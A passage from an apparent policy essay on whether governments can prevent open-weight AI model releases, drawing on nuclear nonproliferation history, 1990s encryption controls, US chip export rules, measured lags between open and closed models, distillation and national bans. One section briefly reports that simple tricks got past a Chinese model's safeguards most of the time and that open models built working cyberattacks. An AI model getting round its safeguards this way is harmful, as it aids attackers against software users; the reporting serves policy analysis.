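Other scholars mostly accept the argument but question how much American sanctions achieved. In a discussion of Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald points out that the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls at about the same time, which makes the effects of the sanctions and the controls hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb. He also doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions, since a reward for stopping and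 a penalty for continuing both make stopping more attractive.

Miller's two conditions correspond to the two factors in *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that outsiders will follow through on a threat and *L* is the loss the penalty would cause. South Korea faced a credible threat and a ruinous loss. Pakistan in the 1980s also had a lot to lose, but it had good reason to doubt that Washington would follow through. North Korea had so little trade with the United States that American sanctions could hardly hurt it, and China would not impose penalties severe enough to hurt it.

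By this reasoning, outsiders would have a fair chance of talking Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates out of a release, because both depend heavily on trade with countries that might object. China also trades a great deal with the United States and its allies, but it doesn't rely on them for protection, and it can retaliate, which most of the countries in Miller's successful cases could not.

His findings also suggest that threats work best before a government has committed itself. Outsiders who want to influence open-weight releases would therefore do better to announce the consequences before a model is trained than to wait until the developer has named a release date.

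### Withheld technology and badly run programmes

Export controls have a weaker record than sanctions. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who had advised the US State Department, examined how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge. He also drew on formerly secret British and American studies of how hard it would be to develop one. He concluded that nearly any state can now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. Fourteen countries had done it with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

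Ordinary manufacturing had changed. The machine tools needed to make a centrifuge were state of the art in the 1950s and commonplace by the 1980s, so controls that had once kept the technology from countries gradually stopped working. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Most of the countries that learned to make centrifuges never built a weapon. They seemed content with being able to build one, and valued their ties with the rest of the world more than having it.

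Kemp's conclusion implies that bombs became easier to build, which seems hard to reconcile with Hymans's finding that programmes became slower and failed more often. Hymans blames management. Scientists do this work well when their superiors leave technical decisions to them, as in the early American, Soviet, British and French programmes. The rulers behind many later programmes promoted loyal people over competent ones, set impossible deadlines and played their scientists off against each other. China was an exception because the general in charge protected his experts from Mao's politics. Kemp agrees that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for such reasons.

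Miller's argument may explain part of the same pattern. If sanctions deter well-connected countries from starting nuclear weapons programs, those that do start them will tend to be isolated dictatorships, which are likely to run their laboratories badly. Outsiders could then deserve some credit for failures that seem to come entirely from bad management.

Kemp's work applies to AI better than Hymans's. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year, much as centrifuges got easier to make, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI doesn't even depend on a scarce material like the one the nuclear cartel could withhold. Bad management is not much of a safeguard, because by the time a government decides whether to allow a release, one of its developers has already built the model. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, have plainly avoided the management failures that stopped Libya's nuclear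 program.

### Attacks on nuclear sites, and Iran

When sanctions and export controls fail, outsiders sometimes turn to force. Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use a bomb or behave aggressively, and above all when the two had fought each other before. In 2020, other researchers reproduced the finding about past conflict from the original data.

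Fuhrmann and Kreps were cautious about whether attacks work. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they observed that Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were the only peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities up to then. Each target was in one known place, and the 1981 raid also scared off France, Iraq's main supplier. In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, the United States and its allies missed many Iraqi sites because they didn't know about them. Hymans thinks even the 1981 raid backfired. In his view, the half-built reactor was not a real threat, and its destruction prompted Saddam to order a secret weapons programme.

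Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites was less likely than the news suggested, because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. They also thought an attack would probably not work, because the sites were scattered and Iran's scientists could rebuild. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The prediction that an attack would probably not work has held up well so far.

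Iran responded by shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites. That November, the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, passed a resolution calling for full cooperation, and Iran then cancelled an agreement on the inspectors' return (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. A memorandum ended the war in June. Its draft terms required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions being waived but not ended, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

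The talks that were supposed to follow have stalled. On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. It also will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its conditions are met.

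Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA no longer knows where all of it is or what condition it is in. However, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Stephen N R found no verified evidence that Iran had used this gap in the agency's knowledge to move towards a weapon.

By Hymans's dating, Iran's nuclear weapons effort has lasted 41 years, and it still has not produced a bomb. Outsiders are partly responsible, though Iran has also hesitated to take the last steps. Two military campaigns destroyed a great deal of equipment, but the uranium and the expertise remain, and the campaigns left outsiders unable to monitor either.

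### Khan's sales abroad

An open-weight release supplies other people, so what Khan did after he had helped Pakistan is a closer parallel than Pakistan's own programme.

From 1987 Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. It made components in Malaysia, shipped them through Dubai and relied on European engineers and middlemen. Libya also got a bomb design, evidently the Chinese one. British and American intelligence eventually recruited people inside the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

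Outsiders took more than 16 years to shut down Khan's network. Those years did less damage than they might have, because every customer still had to build and run a large plant, which outsiders could look for, bargain over or bomb. Libya never got its centrifuges working properly, and Iran needed almost two decades to build an industry from what it bought. North Korea's first bombs used plutonium from its own reactor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to build such a plant.

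Khan's stock included bomb designs in electronic form, which can be copied just as model weights can. Swiss investigators found such designs on computers belonging to a family of engineers who had worked for him. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files, but nobody could rule out other copies.

States have also supplied nuclear technology deliberately. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that they tend to help countries that share an enemy with them, and are less willing when the recipient might limit the supplier's power or when a superpower can punish the supplier. Chinese help to Pakistan fits this pattern, but an open release does not fit it well because the supplier cannot choose who gets the model. A government that thinks like Kroenig's suppliers should be wary of publishing anything with military value, so China's willingness to allow K3's release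 suggests that it sees little such value in the model.

Suppliers have also been easier to persuade than governments that wanted a bomb for themselves. France gave up its sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. China changed its behaviour in the 1990s, after American officials threatened sanctions over a Chinese company's sale of about 5,000 centrifuge magnets to Pakistan. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. The next year it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and in return the United States let American companies sell reactors to China.

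These were valuable concessions from a great power that the United States could not simply coerce, and China gave up only some exports and some goodwill in Tehran to make them. They are probably the most encouraging precedent for bargaining with Beijing over open weights. But they came too late to keep the Chinese bomb design from Pakistan, which had held it for more than ten years.

### Stakes, delay and second chances

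Bhutto thought Pakistan might not survive another war with India. North Korea's leaders saw what happened to Saddam Hussein, who had no bomb, and later to Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up trying to get one and died in an uprising backed by NATO air power. No government's survival depends on publishing a model, so it is hard to imagine a government accepting losses like North Korea's to publish one.

But the stakes are lower for outsiders as well. The United States let Pakistan finish a nuclear weapon because it wanted help in Afghanistan. A president who wanted a trade agreement with China would find it much easier to overlook an open-weight model, at least until one had done serious harm. Pakistan's history is better evidence of how easily outsiders lose interest than of a determined government's strength, which it is usually said to prove.

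The nuclear programmes also moved slowly enough for diplomacy. Pakistan's lasted 18 years by Hymans's count, which gave Washington time to impose sanctions, waive them and impose them again. The Agreed Framework delayed North Korea's plutonium by eight years. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and K3's weights followed its launch by eleven days. A legislature is unlikely to pass a sanctions law in that time. Other governments would have to rely on rules already in place, like the American aid laws of the 1970s, which took effect when a country crossed a stated line. A president can still get around such rules, as Reagan and Bush did by signing the certificates for Pakistan.

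A delay of a few months may still be useful if defenders use it, for example, to fix software flaws that the closed models have already found. It would help much less against biological weapons, because those defences take years to build.

Late pressure can undo a nuclear programme. South Africa dismantled its bombs, Libya shipped its equipment to the United States, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Even North Korea could in principle hand over its arsenal. But a government cannot recall a model once it is published, so late pressure can only affect later releases. France and China had also delivered a good deal before they stopped, and their promises covered only what they had not yet sent.

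## Whether control of chips and model access reaches a foreign developer

A government that objects to a release after the developer has announced the date has very little time to stop it. Chip controls work much earlier, because a developer can't publish a model it couldn't train. A country that keeps chips from a foreign developer may therefore prevent a release without persuading anyone. The United States already keeps chips from Chinese companies on a large scale, although it does so to slow Chinese AI in general rather than to stop the publication of weights in particular.

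### The supply chain and the American rules

Advanced AI chips depend on the supply chain that Horowitz and Kahn describe, in which Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which very few companies can make, to supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

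Refusing to sell finished chips hurts a Chinese developer at once, but it also creates customers for Chinese chipmakers. Refusing to sell lithography machines takes longer to work but is harder to get around, because China must learn to build the machines before it can make the best chips in quantity. Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, but accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays.

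The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has been tightening its controls on advanced computing since October 2022. In 2024 BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to the controls, and extended them to more goods made outside the United States. American rules can apply to a foreign factory if it relies on American technology.

The controls have also loosened in some ways. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, set out conditions for licensing some chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register text, the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, which could still be a lot of chips.

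### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use it over the internet. BIS (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

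The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the rule also applies if someone buys chips for another purpose and later starts using them this way. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already had such customers got until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

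A separate part of the rule now requires a licence for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, as are recommendation systems for shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

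"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100s before the requirement applies.

A cluster of 760 H100s is enough to train a good model slowly. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues used for hidden clusters, it would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. Training a model shaped like Kimi K3 would take between five and six months, based on a rough and probably low estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 42 years. The rule therefore does little to prevent another K3, but it is a strong barrier to renting the computing power for a much larger model.

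It hardly affects people who only want to run a published model. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, about 4% of the threshold.

A Chinese developer could also rent from several data centres, each below the threshold. The rule adds up the chips in centres that are linked to work as one, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether their chips would be counted together. Centres without such links are much less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A front company with a hidden Chinese owner may be a bigger problem, since the requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

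### Scarcity and evasion

Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek say they are short of chips, though Moonshot said so while advertising its efficiency, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said so while talking to investors.

Their engineering choices fit what they say. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from post-training. A base model comes from the first and usually most expensive stage of training, when the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to carry out tasks, often by rewarding successful attempts. Reusing a base model saves a lot of computing power, though a company with plenty of chips might also do this to save time.

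Smugglers also get chips past the controls. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before May 2025, which would come to about 5,000 chips at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s. A developer that received all of them could have done the estimated computation for K3 in less than a month. The chips may well have gone to many buyers, and a developer also uses a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run. Still, one network could have supplied enough chips to help a developer significantly. According to Stan, American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

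Chinese chips fill some of the gap. They are worse, but Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on them, so a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. Better methods have the same effect as extra chips. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, if accurate, was equivalent to having 2.5 times the hardware.

### How far behind open-weight models are

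If chip controls are holding Chinese developers back, the best open-weight models should trail the best closed American ones, and they do. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time between the earliest date on which a closed model reached a given score and the date an open-weight model appeared that scored no higher on the same index. By this method, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

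The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it.

The researchers also had models attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and no one was defending the networks.

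The evidence on Kimi K3 was more mixed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at building the visible part of websites, and noted that estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag had reassured American policymakers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's launch by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which runs code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so on 20. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it finished the whole attack in one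 of its ten attempts. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new simulated networks with stronger defences, on which K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot had cut hacking data from its training, but the model evidently still had considerable ability. AISI thinks the lag has stayed about the same since July. Open-weight models have still become more capable, so people who download them can now do more damage than they could in the summer.

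Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability score. Its *Open-weight models* reports a May 2026 finding that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used a version of the score for hacking alone, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind on its own combined measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

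| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
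| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on better-defended networks | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

The figures vary partly because the researchers tested different models and used different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models from different years, because old tests are too easy to separate the newest models and new tests are too hard to separate the older ones. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, which makes their models look closer to the leaders than they are.

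People can also disagree about what counts as catching up. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 could do this too, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 and rated its hacking ability the highest among open-weight models. Barry's lag, counted back from Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 in August, would match it with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well.

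### Why a lag is only a delay

Researchers can calculate a lag only after an open-weight model has reached the level they are measuring, so if controls had kept an ability from spreading, there would be no lag to measure. If the lag holds steady at five months, what closed models could do in June is available for download in November.

The lag doesn't show how much the chip controls achieved, either. The big American companies spend about nine times as much on AI as their Chinese counterparts, so China would probably trail even without the controls. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, not from when its developer first has it working, so it leaves out whatever American companies haven't released.

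A simple calculation shows how long a chip shortage ought to delay a developer. Suppose controls leave it with 1/*k* of the computing power its rivals used to reach some level of ability, and that each year it can do *g* times as much with what it has. It catches up with that level after

ln *k* / ln *g* years

because that is how long growth by a factor of *g* a year takes to make up a shortfall of *k*. At the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues cite, *g* is 3 if the developer never gets another chip. If its supply also doubles every year, *g* is 6.

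| Computing power left to the developer | Delay if its supply stays the same | Delay if its supply doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 5 months |
| One fifth | 18 months | 11 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 15 months |
| One twentieth | 33 months | 20 months |

Each further halving of the supply adds the same delay, about eight months in the middle column and five in the last. Tightening therefore has limited returns, and even a developer with a twentieth of its rivals' computing power is delayed by less than three years. The calculation treats computing power as the only obstacle, so it may understate the delay for a developer with too few chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

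Liang's two claims, a twentieth of America's computing power and a lag of two years, fit this formula if *g* is about 4.5. But the measured lags are much shorter. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about a fifth of the American total would imply 11 to 18 months, which is still longer than any lag in the earlier table. Chinese developers are therefore doing better than their country's supply of chips would predict. They may be putting a larger share of their computing power into a few models and leaving other companies to serve customers. They can also use smuggled and rented chips and read what other developers publish. American officials emphasize another explanation, that Chinese companies copy American models.

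Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. An ability that first appears in a giant data centre can therefore be available within a year or two on hardware that no export control was meant to cover.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves computing power because the stronger model's maker has already done much of the trial and error needed to produce good answers. It also gets around chip controls, since the developer needs only a customer's access to the stronger model.

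The White House and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April that describes "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". According to the memorandum, the copies do not match the originals' full performance, but look comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

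The news site The Decoder thinks the joint British and American test of K3 supports the accusation. K3 excelled at web programming but did poorly at building attacks, as one might expect of a model that had learned from another model's answers to common requests. Closed models sold to the public refuse many requests for help with hacking, so someone copying them would collect fewer useful answers on that subject.

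But Moonshot may have worked harder on web programming because more customers will pay for it. Anthropic's Fable 5, the strongest closed model that K3 was compared with, came out only in June, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to learn from it before launching K3. And if copying had limited Moonshot to imitating everyday answers, K3.1 Pro's hacking ability should have stayed far behind. Lebovic similarly argued in April that the hacking skills of GLM 5.1, an earlier Chinese model, disproved the claim that distilled models are always inferior.

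GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by copying. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai could not have queried it through an ordinary account, yet GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about four months later. Z.ai may have learned from other closed models, but it probably had to develop much of this capability itself.

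Distillation also can't supply everything a developer needs. Moonshot still had to work out how to train a model as large as K3 on a limited number of chips, and a closed model's answers would not have included the design of Moonshot's training system. So distillation probably shortens the lag but is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Measuring its contribution properly would require training a model like K3 twice, once without any answers from American models, and no company has a good reason to pay for that.

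American developers can make copying harder by checking who their customers are, closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar questions, and showing only a summary of a model's reasoning. The most effective step is to sell a model to fewer people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though its concern was hacking rather than distillation. That is expensive for a company that depends on sales, and it doesn't stop copiers from using the answers they have already collected.

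### What tighter controls could do to a release

If the United States enforced the November rule strictly, stopped licensing chip sales to China and shut down most of the smuggling, and if American developers found a way to block distillation, Chinese models would fall further behind, perhaps by a year or more. Moonshot would still finish its next model, though later or smaller than planned. If Beijing wanted that model published, the chip rules would not stop Moonshot from uploading it.

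Models that are already public would soften the effect of these controls, because each release reduces the computing power that the next developer needs. GLM-5.3 showed how much a developer can add to an existing base model through post-training alone. Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can start from there instead of training a new model from scratch. Developers can also distill from a strong enough open-weight model, which doesn't require an account that an American company could close.

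Controls would be most effective against a model that needs far more computing power than K3. If some catastrophic ability first appeared in training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer would need about 100,000 H100s for four months to reach it. It could not get that many chips by renting a few hundred at a time or from one smuggling network, and satellites could see the data centre. A couple of years' delay at that point could be very valuable because it would give governments time to negotiate. But the delay would be temporary, because the computing power required would keep falling.

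A short delay would give defenders less time than it seems to, because attackers can learn from the fixes that software companies publish. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates. Software companies would have to find flaws sooner and also deliver fixes faster.

Washington could also relax some of its chip controls in exchange for a real Chinese safety review before the most dangerous releases. Unlike withholding chips, this would put pressure on the decision to publish. It would also ease the chip shortage that makes publishing attractive to Chinese companies, but more chips would help them train stronger models sooner.

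## What a ban by one country achieves

A government that cannot persuade Beijing to review its releases can still pass laws at home. A "ban" on open-weight models can mean any of four measures, and each affects different people:

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid domestic developers to publish weights | Every developer in the country, before release | Foreign developers and everyone who downloads their models |
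| Forbid people to use or host foreign weights | Companies, hosting sites and cloud providers in the country | Users abroad, and people at home who quietly run their own copy |
| Sanction the foreign developer | The developer's suppliers, partners and paying customers | Anyone who already has the files or can get them from someone else |
| Bar government purchases | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |

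### What each measure can do

Only a ban on publishing can keep a model's weights private. An American ban would apply to companies such as Reflection AI and Meta. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American startup, released a 501-billion-parameter model called Beam in October, and MacCarthy wrote in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2. But the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and an American ban would leave all of them online.

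A ban on using or hosting foreign weights works mainly through the cloud companies that most users of a large model depend on. Large businesses would mostly comply too, because their customers and auditors ask what software they run. The ban would not affect a provider in Singapore that sells K3 to a customer in Brazil. The White House considered a softer version in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Under it, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies could honestly give such a guarantee for any model, so the rule might have worked almost like a ban.

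The main tool for sanctioning a developer is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Axios reported that listing a Chinese developer would effectively cut off American access to its models. But the list formally restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, so much of the effect on users would come from lawyers advising caution. Because someone who already has K3's files needs nothing more from Moonshot, sanctions would do more as a threat before a release than as a punishment afterwards.

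Congress has already restricted government use of AI from DeepSeek and the investment firm High Flyer. AGORA records the restriction in section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls the first American statute to ban specific foreign AI products. Lawmakers have since proposed going further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers and extends to "derivative models", which include models made by retraining, merging or distilling a restricted one.

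Zhou expects such rules to make companies that serve the government wary of Chinese models in general. The derivative clause would be hard to enforce, because an agency can check whether a product runs K3 much more easily than whether its maker trained it on K3's answers. Purchasing rules protect the government's own systems, but they don't stop criminals from using K3.

### American law on published weights

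An American ban on publishing would probably need a new regulation or law. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, do not apply to most publicly available software that can be passed on without restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. If the regulations covered model weights, a developer might need a licence to send them to one customer in Dubai but not to post them for everyone. China's October draft has the same odd feature.

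The Biden administration kept this approach in its January 2025 rule on model weights. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, however much compute their training had used. Each stronger open-weight release, from any country, would therefore have exempted more closed models.

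The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS does not enforce the category the rule created for weights. He says open weights were left uncontrolled because nobody can practically contain them once they are public. That is a good reason not to regulate copies of a published model, but it does not justify letting a developer publish the next one.

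The treatment of weaker closed models resembles an older test in export law called foreign availability. Under that test, officials ask whether a foreign source supplies a product of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make an American control pointless. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that unilateral controls are generally less effective when foreigners can supply the same thing.

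Anyone can copy published weights, so they always meet the quantity condition, and the test depends on quality. The test would have counted against blocking OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, because Chinese open-weight models did about as well on evaluations of dangerous biology. It would not have prevented a control on the weights of Fable 5 in June 2026, when nobody had published the weights of an equally capable model.

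Under the Berman Amendment, an exception in sanctions law, the president's emergency economic powers do not extend to "informational materials". If the president used those powers to ban Americans from downloading free Chinese weights, opponents would argue that the weights are informational materials. Congress could override the exception with a new statute, but that statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

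### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States tried for years to stop the spread of strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. It classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and companies that wanted to export a mass-market product generally had to limit its keys to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, which allow roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days by trying keys on idle computers.

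Strong encryption had already spread by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. The export controls applied to electronic code but not to printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters exported its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back in. Nobody could do this with Kimi K3, which would fill hundreds of millions of pages. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the US government let companies export most consumer encryption after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified officials.

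The controls slowed the everyday use of strong encryption, because many foreigners used whatever came with their browser, but they did not stop anyone who went looking for it. Intelligence agencies may well have considered the slowdown worthwhile. This supports MacCarthy's point that a ban can work on ordinary users even if determined ones get round it. But the weakened products also did harm that outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

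Model weights should in one way be easier to control than encryption, because a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while training a leading model takes a company with thousands of chips. The American ban on encryption exports faced possible competitors in dozens of countries. A ban on publishing frontier weights would face them in very few, but some of those competitors already give their models away.

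The encryption dispute also produced most of the American law on whether code is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts still allow some limits, and in 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

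Unlike source code, which people write partly for other people to read, weights come out of a training process, and nobody can read them as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible advice for a government that wants its rule to survive in court, because a system that let officials refuse a release without a deadline, published reasons or an appeal would be easy to challenge.

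### The bans on DeepSeek's app

The bans on DeepSeek in early 2025 concerned its app. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems within days, and in mid-February the company withdrew its app from South Korean app stores at the regulator's request. None of this affected the weights of DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft was already offering R1 from its own data centres, and the American company Perplexity soon published a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

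The bans largely achieved their purpose, because the regulators were worried about personal data going to China, and running R1 elsewhere prevented that. They are weak evidence about whether a ban could keep a dangerous capability from spreading. The South Korean case is a little more encouraging for outsiders. By controlling access to the South Korean market, a regulator with no authority over DeepSeek in China got the company to revise its privacy policy in about ten weeks, and the app returned in late April. But giving up open weights would be a much larger concession than rewriting a privacy policy.

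### The June 2026 order against two closed models

Governments have much more control over a model that stays on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

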